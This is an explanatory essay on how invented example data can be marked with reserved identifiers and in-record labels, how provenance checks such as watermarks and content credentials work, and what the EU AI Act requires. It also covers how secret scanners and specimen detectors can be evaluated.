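In a newer study, *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven older open models whose training data included the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 5,000 prompts per run, such as "please send an email to". On average, 15 of the 939 distinct phone numbers it wrote and 27 of the 1,632 email addresses were in the Enron emails.

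These shares are far lower than in the DeepMind study, but Perez and colleagues counted any match in the training data, while Makhlouf and colleagues counted only matches with Enron, so the difference doesn't show that models have improved. In the newer study, the problem also grew with model size. When the prompt was a blank email header, 0.3% of the addresses from the smallest model were real Enron addresses, compared with 7.5% from the largest, which has six billion parameters.

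Neither study can count how many of the phone numbers a model makes up belong to real people. In the DeepMind study, 2,311 phone numbers weren't in the training data, and any of them might have been a stranger's. Privacy audits can miss these matches too. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), a framework for auditing synthetic data, counts a phone number as a disclosure if it is rare in the source data and also appears in the synthetic data. It doesn't count a number that happens to match someone outside the source data, even though that person can still get calls.

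The risk from chance matches adds up quickly. If a model picks numbers at random, then

chance of reaching at least one real person = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

where f is the share of possible numbers that are in use and k is how many numbers the model makes up. With an invented f of 0.3, a log with three phone numbers has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of including a real one. The only way to bring this down to zero is to use numbers for which f is zero.

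### Identifiers that belong to nobody

RFC 2606, the 1999 standard by Eastlake and Panitz, reserves domain names for use in examples. Phone regulators and payment companies keep their own lists of example numbers.

| Kind | Values for examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | example.com, example.net, example.org, and any name ending in .example, .test or .invalid | Similar names, such as test.com, are ordinary domains |
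| IP address | 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255; 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255; 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 | Only 768 addresses |
| UK phone number | 07700 900000 to 900999 (mobile); 020 7946 0000 to 0999 (London); 01632 960000 to 960999 (no real area) | Only some cities have their own block |
| North American phone number | 555-0100 to 555-0199 in an ordinary area code | Only 100 per area code |
| Payment card | 4242 4242 4242 4242 and others | Each payment company has its own list |

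The domains behave differently. Under RFC 6761, a 2013 standard, software should answer at once that a name ending in .invalid doesn't exist, but should look up example.com like any other name. An address ending in .invalid is therefore a good choice when a program should fail visibly if somebody uses sample data by mistake. Example.com is also useful because it shows visitors a short page explaining that the domain is for examples. Names ending in .test are for trying out software and may lead to a working machine on a private network.

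People often miss the exact boundaries of the reserved ranges. The sample email in *Phantoms and Disclosures* has the phone number 212-555-1234, which looks like a number from a film but falls outside the block reserved for fiction, 555-0100 to 555-0199. Its addresses are at email.com, an ordinary domain. Another common mistake is to use an IP address that starts with 192.168, because those are for private networks and many home routers use them.

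Ofcom, the British regulator, reserves some phone numbers for television and radio drama. These include blocks for some large cities, such as Manchester and Leeds, but a model writing a sample letter from a small town has to use 01632, which isn't the code for any real place. A local reader would notice the wrong code, but that does no harm in a sample letter.

Test card numbers have to pass a check that catches typing mistakes. Starting from the right, a program doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of ten. In 4242 4242 4242 4242, the eight 4s double to 8 and add up to 64, and the eight 2s add 16, for a total of 80. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so a made-up card number could be real. The payment company Stripe publishes the 4242 number for testing its software, and a real shop would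 decline it. A privacy detector that only runs the check will flag it as somebody's card.

No organisation reserves names of people, streets or firms for use in examples. A model can use a name that is obviously an example, such as Ann Example, or choose a realistic one and first search to check whether it is already in use, as Nutter and colleagues did for Orrenhaus Labs. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), which describes a collection of 100,000 synthetic people, lists "coincidence screens" among its checks, presumably to find accidental matches with real people. A search can't rule out a match with someone who has never appeared online.

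Sometimes an example needs an email address that works. *Let My Data Go* (2026) tested how data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, respond to requests to delete it. The researchers made up people so that their requests to hundreds of brokers wouldn't affect anyone real. They opened real email accounts for these people because a broker might want confirmation. This is a good alternative to a reserved address, since any mail goes to the researchers. But they also made up phone numbers with real California area codes, and those numbers could belong to strangers.

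### What each kind of mark survives

Reserved identifiers protect strangers, but they don't tell most readers that a record is invented. Few people in Britain would recognise 07700 900 as the start of a phone number reserved for drama. A model should also use marks that ordinary readers can understand, and the placement of those marks matters.

| Mark | When someone copies one row | When a program cleans the page for training | Who recognises it |
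|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence before the example | Lost | Often kept, unless many pages repeat it | Any reader |
| Label inside each record | Kept | Kept if the record is | Any reader |
| Open slot, such as "[customer name]" | Kept until someone fills it | Usually kept in square brackets; curly ones can remove the page | Any reader |
| Reserved identifier | Kept if the row includes it | Privacy filters may mask it | Specialists, and programs with a list |
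| Machine-readable field | Kept if every record has it | Often lost | Programs, and people who open the file |

A sentence such as "The customers below are invented" is the easiest mark to write, and it works well in a conversation, where the user reads it just before the example. But it is also the first mark to be lost. If thousands of examples carry the same sentence, duplicate removal may delete it from training data. A label inside the record is more likely to survive, because each record is different.

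Open slots are best when the reader has to supply the value. A template for a letter to a landlord needs "[your address]", because the reader would have to delete an invented address. Slots can't show what finished data look like, though, and filling them in removes the mark.

A machine-readable field lets a program act on the mark without a person having to notice it. For example, a shop's software could refuse to load any record whose type is "invented_example" into its customer database. A single field at the top of a file no longer covers records that are separated from it, so it is safer to repeat the field in each record. A chart or a pasted paragraph will still leave the field out.

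*ProfileFoundry* marks whole files. Its release includes "manifest hashes", short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file's contents. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that a copy matches the original. If someone changes one character or copies out a single person's record, the fingerprint no longer matches, so it helps a researcher who downloads the collection but not someone who comes across one row of it. Hidden watermarks can stay with a longer passage of text, but a reader needs a detector to find them.

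### One support log, with and without marks

Suppose a manager at Hallworth Shelving, the invented furniture company, asks a model for a sample support log to show new staff. The model writes "Here is a sample log" and then this table. The customers and their problems are all invented.

| Ticket | Date | Customer | Phone | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | 3 March | Priya Dunmore | 07700 900118 | Shelf arrived cracked | Replaced |
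| 4418 | 3 March | Owen Tarrick | 07700 900164 | Two brackets missing | Posted the brackets |
| 4419 | 4 March | Lena Forsby | 07700 900127 | Charged twice | Refunded £84.50 |

The manager knows the log is a sample, but a week later a colleague copies the last row into an email about billing problems and leaves out the sentence above the table. Anyone who reads the email would think the company charged Lena Forsby twice on 4 March. The phone number is reserved for drama, so nobody will get an unwanted call, but the reader has no reason to doubt the rest of the row.

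Here is the same log with marks inside it:

| Ticket | Date | Customer | Email | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAMPLE-1 | 3 March | Invented Customer 1 | customer1@example.com | Shelf arrived cracked | Replaced |
| EXAMPLE-2 | 3 March | Invented Customer 2 | customer2@example.com | Two brackets missing | Posted the brackets |
| EXAMPLE-3 | 4 March | Invented Customer 3 | customer3@example.com | Charged twice | Refunded £84.50 |

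If the colleague copies the last row now, the email will mention ticket EXAMPLE-3 and Invented Customer 3. The log still teaches new staff what a ticket looks like and how to describe a problem. Each row has several marks so that another remains if a privacy filter masks the email address or someone leaves out the ticket number to save space.

For a program, the model could write each row as a separate record with a field for its type:

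```json
{"record_type": "invented_example", "ticket": "EXAMPLE-3",
 "date": "4 March", "customer": "Invented Customer 3",
 "email": "customer3@example.com",
 "problem": "Charged twice", "outcome": "Refunded £84.50"}
```

These marks can still be lost in two ways. Someone may copy only the last two cells, "Charged twice" and "Refunded £84.50". Marking every cell would solve this but make the table tiresome to read. Summaries are a more serious problem. If the manager asks what share of customers had billing problems and the model answers "one in three", the answer includes none of the marks from the rows. The model has to add a new one by writing "one in three customers in the invented log".

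### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and the principles in them bear on examples in different ways.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts "maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" first among its general principles. The lowest of OpenAI's levels of authority for rules, "guideline", covers defaults that a model can drop when the context calls for it. In the February 2025 version, "Be creative" was a guideline and "Do not lie" was one level higher, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. At that higher level, a user has to change the default explicitly. A user who asks for a realistic but fake support log has arguably done that, and the model isn't misleading them when it writes one.

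Anthropic reaches much the same result by exempting performative assertions from its honesty norms. A sample log falls under this exemption because the model and the user both know it is invented. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz treats performative assertions, such as playing devil's advocate or a character, as one of the few exceptions to a very strict personal rule against lying.

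Both approaches depend on what the user knows at the time, which is a weakness for examples. The colleague's email about Lena Forsby went to people who had never seen the conversation, and they came to believe something false even though neither the model nor the manager lied to them. Preventing this means avoiding foreseeable harm to other people, which a model could do badly even while being perfectly honest with its user.

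Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules because rules can't cover every situation, and training a model on a narrow rule can change its character more broadly. It still considers rules worth having when mistakes would be serious, since rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot. Its example of a harmful rule is one that makes a model always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model trained this way might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

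A rule to label every invented detail could lead a model to add disclaimers to bedtime stories and arithmetic problems because they make it look careful. The case for a firm rule is much stronger with phone numbers and addresses, because using a reserved one barely inconveniences the user, while an ordinary one can cause trouble for a stranger who has no say.

### When a label is too much

A novel is the clearest case for leaving labels out. Its readers know that the characters are invented, and a name like "Invented Customer 3" would ruin a scene in a furniture shop. Labeling everything would also make readers pay less attention to the labels that matter. The model should leave labels out even of a novel's letters, news reports and medical notes, which people can copy out as easily as a support log. Labeling them would spoil the book for every reader to prevent an occasional mistake, and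 the title page already shows what kind of book it is.

Reserved phone numbers are still worth using in fiction. The 2003 film *Bruce Almighty* showed God's phone number without an area code, and people around the United States who had that number got calls asking for God. The home video version used a 555 number instead, which made no difference to the story.

Test data are harder to mark because they sometimes have to look real. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes invented medical notes for work on detecting patients' personal details. Every note has a phone or fax number with a German city's area code, and some have an email address at an ordinary provider. The notes also include decoys, such as diseases named after people and numbers that resemble case numbers. If every email address ended in example.com, a detector trained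 on the notes might learn to look for that ending and miss real patients' addresses.

Realistic notes can still be marked as invented. The researchers label the identifiers in their notes, with 17 kinds of label for details that can identify someone directly and 8 for details that mostly do so in combination. A similar field could record that the patient is invented. The detector would process only the text of the note, while anyone who opened the data file would see the field. Someone could still publish the text alone, with contact details that may belong to real people. A developer could reduce that risk by using domains it owns, which can look ordinary, and phone numbers reserved for drama, mixed from several blocks so that the detector can't rely on one prefix.

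Someone planning a fraud might also ask for realistic, unlabelled records and say they are for testing. Reserved identifiers help here too, because a fraudster who wants the victim to get in touch can't use an invoice whose phone number doesn't ring, though a tester usually can. The bank details matter even more, and a model can leave those as open slots.

A model doesn't need to mark examples that are plainly hypothetical. If a teacher asks for an arithmetic problem and the model writes that Ann has three apples, readers will know Ann is invented, and believing she was real would do no harm. Phrases such as "suppose that" or "imagine a shop" also show that a case is hypothetical, but they are lost if someone copies only the sentence that follows. A hypothetical patient with a named drug and dose therefore needs more than an opening "suppose".

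### A rule a designer could apply

The cases above suggest a rule in four parts:

1. If the user wants a fact, find it or say that it is missing. An example must never fill the gap, since that would be undisclosed substitution.
2. Use reserved identifiers wherever they exist, in fiction as well. Make an exception only when the task needs something they can't provide, and then use addresses that the user controls if possible.
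3. Put a label inside every piece that someone could copy out and mistake for a real record.
4. Leave that label out if the user asks for unlabelled text, or if the form makes it obvious that the content is invented. If there is any doubt about what the user knows, mention once, outside the text, which parts are invented.

| Request | Identifiers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy's phone number | The real one, or none | Not an example |
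| A sample support log | Reserved | In every row |
| A letter template | Open slots | The slots are enough |
| A chapter of a novel | Reserved | None |
| Notes for training a privacy detector | Realistic, on domains the developer owns | In a field of each record |
| An arithmetic problem | None needed | None |
| A practice case for medical students | Reserved, or none | In the case's first sentence |

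The third part takes the most judgement, and a model is badly placed to exercise it because it has the whole conversation in its prompt, which later readers won't have. To get round this, a designer can have the model, or a second one, check the line of a draft that looks most like a factual record, without access to the conversation. If that line could pass for a report about a real person or firm, it needs a label.

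The practice case in the last row is an example. "A three-week-old boy was brought in with blue lips" could come from a real case report. Adding "In this fictional case" to the start would make it clear that the boy is invented. The phrase would not have spoiled a teaching column in *Paediatrics & Child Health*, and it would have stayed with the opening sentence when other authors quoted it.

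## How the marks and the model's judgement can be checked

A program can check whether the phone number on an invoice is in a range reserved for examples, without using a language model. This kind of check can't identify a sample invoice that has no marks, but a language model may still classify it as probably a sample. Researchers have to test the model on many documents whose origin they already know to find out how far to trust that judgement.

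The table shows the results of five outside checks on the sample credit report on Hallworth Shelving, the invented company that pays its suppliers late. In this example, a person wrote the report and posted it on an ordinary website. The results are also invented.

| Check | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved ranges | The email address is at example.com | The address belongs to no real company |
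| Company register | No entry | No registered company has this name |
| Search of open training data | One document with the same wording | Models trained on that data may have learned the text |
| Content credential | None | Nothing |
| Watermark | None | Nothing |

### Reserved ranges and registers

To check a phone number, a program removes the spaces and the country code and sees whether the remaining digits fall in a reserved range. Both 07700 900118 and +44 7700 900118 match. For a web or email address, it has to compare the end of the domain name, one part at a time. If it only searches for "example.com", it will also match longer, ordinary domains that contain that text.

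A phone number or address that matches a reserved one belongs to nobody. The rest of the record could still be true, because someone publishing a real complaint may replace the customer's phone number with a reserved one. Finding no match proves very little, since many sample documents use ordinary-looking details.

A checker needs its own list of example domains, because ordinary software treats them like any others and looking up whether a domain is in use can mislead. Cheshire and Krochmal (2013) point out in *Special-Use Domain Names* that www.example.org is registered and has a website, which explains that the name is not available for registration. A program that took a working website as a sign of a real company would accept every address at that domain.

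For other details, a checker can consult an official record, such as a company register or a register of clinical trials. An entry shows that the company or trial exists, but not that a particular statement about it is true. For example, a sample invoice can name a real company as the buyer. Similarly, finding a paper doesn't show that its contents are true. In 2024 a search would have found both bixonimania papers, and for years it would have found all of the Canadian teaching columns in a real medical journal.

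A missing entry is evidence only if the register should contain the thing being checked. British limited companies must appear in the Companies House register, so a missing one is probably invented or misspelled. A sole trader who makes shelves doesn't have to register there. No public register lists a shop's customers or a doctor's patients, so this check can't show whether Dora Hallworth exists.

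### Searching the training data

When developers publish their training data, anyone can look for the source of a suspicious answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in answers from the institute's OLMo models that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them.

Suppose a model writes that the invented company Hallworth Shelving "still owes a timber merchant £18,200", and a search of the training data finds the same words in one document. This is good evidence that the model learned the claim there, because other pages are unlikely to mention the same debt. A match on "thank you for your order" would be no evidence of where the model learned the phrase, since a huge number of pages contain it. Even with a good match, somebody has to open the original web page to check whether it was a sample, because the stored text may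 have lost the heading that marked it as one.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may have reworded its source, read it in the prompt or made the claim up. An unusual name helps, since a model can hardly discuss bixonimania under another name. A search for the word could have shown whether the disease was in the chatbots' training data in April 2024, but the companies behind those chatbots don't publish that data, so only they could have run it.

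### Signed content credentials

A content credential is a signed note, usually stored inside a file, about where the file came from. The program that makes the file calculates a fingerprint of its contents and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the note and that nobody has changed the file since. A forger can copy a source tag onto another document, but a copied signature fails the check because the new document has a different fingerprint.

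According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company attaches C2PA credentials to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. C2PA is an open standard that camera manufacturers and photo-editing software also use, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). A valid credential on a picture of an invoice shows that Claude made or processed the picture, but not whether the customer exists.

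Credentials are also easy to lose. Converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove them, and plain text pasted into an email can't store them.

A stationery site could in principle sign a statement that its sample invoices are invented. A reader could then be sure that the site made the statement, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### What a watermark shows

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally, a random number determines which word the model uses. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the words follow the pattern. Claude's version is based on SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind.

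In a simplified version, the model faces n choices between two equally good words, and the key settles all of them. A person writing without the key would agree with it about half the time, so

chance of matching the whole pattern by luck = (1/2)ⁿ

With 20 choices, the probability of a match by chance is about one in a million. With three, as in a very short letter, it is one in eight, so a match is weak evidence. Real detectors also have to allow for some mismatches, because people edit text.

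The watermark is weak wherever the model has little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, and code usually leaves little choice too. An invented customer can have almost any name, so a made-up record might carry a stronger watermark than a factual one of the same length. But a true story told in a chatty style also leaves plenty of choice, so the strength of a watermark couldn't reliably separate made-up text from factual text.

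A watermark is evidence that a machine chose the words, but it doesn't show whether the content is invented. The table gives four examples, assuming each text is long enough for detection.

| Text | Claude watermark? | Real people? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's letters to real customers, translated by Claude | Yes | Yes |
| Sample letters written by Claude | Yes | No |
| A shop's letters to real customers, written by its staff | No | Yes |
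| A fictional teaching case written by a doctor | No | No |

A corpus filter that treated watermarked text as fiction would remove the translated letters and keep the teaching case, which is the opposite of what a curator trying to remove false records wants.

The lack of a watermark proves little even about who wrote a text, because somebody may have paraphrased it or another company's model may have written it with a different key. Most people can't check for a Claude watermark because Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own output.

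### What European law requires

AI companies are adding these marks largely because Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems in the EU to mark the output in a way that software can detect. The European Commission stresses that the code of practice on how to comply is voluntary, but that the requirement is legally binding.

The dates below come from the law firm Reed Smith and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

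| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Publication of the final code of practice |
| 8 and 9 July 2026 | The Commission and then the EU's AI Board judge the code adequate |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes guidelines on what Article 50 covers |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 takes effect, and newly launched systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty extends to systems launched before August |
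| 2 February 2027 | Deadline for making different companies' watermark detectors work together |

The marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

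The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for signed metadata in files that can hold it. Free-form text can't hold metadata, so the code calls only for a watermark, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens, which is roughly 150 words according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Because watermarks are less reliable in text than in other media, the code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts.

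None of these rules appears to require companies to mark examples as invented. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that the marks concern how the content was created and its artificial origin. If a model writes a 500-word answer that includes a sample invoice, the watermark runs through the whole answer, as it would if the invoice were real.

Many invented examples don't need even that mark. If a model wrote the 51-word Hallworth letter by itself, the letter would be too short for the code's watermark. Mock customers in a test program are exempt because the Commission excludes source code, including its comments. The marking duty also doesn't apply to specimens that people write themselves.

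Article 50 requires organisations that use AI professionally to visibly label some content, including deep fakes. The law defines deep fakes as images, audio or video, so a written record of an invented customer can't be one. A realistic AI-generated photograph of that customer might be, because the Commission takes the definition to include people who could plausibly exist.

The other case is text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An unreviewed, AI-written health article about an invented patient would need a label saying that AI wrote it, but the publisher wouldn't have to say that the patient is invented. The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include fantasy novels.

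### What secret scanners show

Programmers face a similar problem with passwords and keys, and researchers have measured it much better. People sometimes publish code containing live passwords, which attackers can find. The same code contains many dummies, such as "changeme" or "your-key-here". A program called a secret scanner has to flag the live ones and ignore the dummies.

Older scanners look for known formats and for strings that seem random. They measure randomness as entropy:

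entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that each different character makes up, and Σ means adding up the results for all the different characters. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0, and eight different characters score 3. But "changeme" scores 2.75, because only the letter e repeats, so an obvious dummy looks almost as random as a good eight-character password. Longer keys are easier to tell from ordinary words, but so are harmless strings such as file fingerprints. Rahman, Wahab and Sohan (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, say such tools raise many false alarms because they take little account of context.

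Researchers usually score scanners in two ways:

precision = live secrets flagged / everything flagged

recall = live secrets flagged / all live secrets

Suppose a project contains 100 live secrets, and a scanner raises 400 alarms, 80 of them correct. Its precision is 20% and its recall is 80%. (These figures are invented.)

Each of the nine scanners tested in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) raised too many false alarms, missed too many secrets, or did both. Five had a precision below 7%, so more than nine in ten of their alarms were false. GitHub's scanner had the best precision but found only 6% of the secrets. Programmers may stop reading alarms that are mostly false, and they have little reason to feel safe when a scanner like GitHub's finds nothing.

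Language models can use the surrounding code to judge whether a password is real. For example, a comment may say that the password is only for tests. Rahman and colleagues tried several models on a dataset from 818 GitHub repositories. Finetuning improved all of them and greatly reduced false alarms. The researchers also tested smaller models that a company could run on its own computers, so it wouldn't have to send live passwords to another company.

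A third score, accuracy, is the share of all strings that a scanner classifies correctly. It can be very misleading when live secrets are rare. If only one string in a hundred is a live secret, a scanner that never flags anything is 99% accurate. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) reports accuracy along with precision, recall and a correlation measure that would give such a scanner no credit.

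Even the correct answers can be hard to establish. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can find leaked secrets without reacting to placeholders. The test uses CredData, a collection of code files in which each suspicious string is labelled as a true secret, a false alarm or unknown. OpenAI counts only the first group as secrets. It reports results for the original dataset and for a corrected version, which suggests that some of the original labels were wrong. A collection of sample documents would need an "unknown" label too.

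A secret scanner can test a key on the service that issued it. If the key works, it is live; if it fails, it may be a dummy or a real key that somebody has cancelled. Most customer and patient records can't be tested this way, so precision figures for secret scanners may overstate what specimen detectors can achieve.

### Testing the model's own judgement

Existing tests of whether a model can tell real things from invented ones have mostly used easy cases. The reality-separation tests used real things that were famous, and the truth probes used simple statements. A better test would use records about little-known people and firms, taken from public sources or from people who have agreed to take part.

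The researchers would make an invented version of each real record by changing its names, dates and amounts but keeping its layout and style. They shouldn't have a language model write the invented records from scratch, because the model under test could then score well by recognising machine-written prose. All the records should be newer than the model's training data, and the researchers should switch off its search tool, so that it can't remember the real records or look them up.

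They would then show each record with and without a cue. For an invented record, the cue could be the heading "Sample". For a real one, it should be similar wording that doesn't mark the record as invented, such as a furniture shop's offer of free wood samples. The results in the table are invented.

| Record | Judged invented without the cue | Judged invented with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 12% | 91% |
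| Real | 10% | 14% |

This model uses the label well. Without it, the model flags real and invented records as doubtful about equally often, so its judgement is little better than chance. The word "samples" also leads it to flag a few more real records.

A very high score without the cues would be a reason to inspect the test, because nothing in the text should separate twins that really match. The invented records may have an accidental flaw, such as too many round amounts. The best answer to a record without cues is usually "I can't tell", so the test should allow that answer and count it separately.

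The test should also include formats that the model wasn't trained on. If its developer trained it to spot sample letters and invoices, the researchers could add laboratory reports, ships' logs and unfamiliar labels such as *Muster*, the German word for a specimen. They should not split pages from one website between the training and test sets, because those pages often share a template, and a model could learn to recognise the template instead of learning what a specimen is.

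Users seldom ask whether a document is trustworthy, so at least half the test questions should be ordinary ones, such as "Does this company pay its suppliers on time?" If the model simply answered yes or no from an invented record, the researchers would count that record as missed. Ordinary questions also make the model less likely to recognise the test and become unusually careful.

Finally, the two kinds of error need separate scores:

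missed specimens = invented records treated as real / all invented records

wrongly doubted records = real records treated as invented / all real records

Averaging a model's error rates on example content and on real records would hide the difference between them. A model that doubts everything catches every example, but it is useless to someone who wants a real shop's opening hours.

### When specimens are rare

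A test with equal numbers of real and invented records can make a detector look far better than it will be in use. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common specimens are:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of records that are invented, r is the share of invented records that the detector catches, and f is the share of real records that it wrongly flags. The table shows the results for 10,000 records when r is 90% and f is 5%. All the figures are hypothetical.

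| Share of records that are invented | Specimens caught | Real records wrongly doubted | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Nearly all its alarms are correct in a balanced test, where half the records are invented, but more than five in six are false when only one record in a hundred is invented. The real share of invented records probably differs a lot between a site that sells templates and a company's own records.

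For 90% of its alarms to be correct when specimens are 1% of records, this detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of real records. If a model makes no mistakes on n real records, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. To show an error rate below 0.1%, the researchers would need to test the detector on about 3,000 real records without a single mistake.

A detector with many false alarms can still save work. In the 1% row, a person who checks all 585 alarms finds 90 specimens, or one for every six or seven pages, compared with one in a hundred when reading pages at random. To check an alarm, the person could open the original page, look for a heading or disclaimer, and consult a register where one exists.

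False alarms also do less damage when the response is mild, such as tagging pages as possible specimens and keeping their text. A curator who deleted all 585 pages would lose 495 real records.
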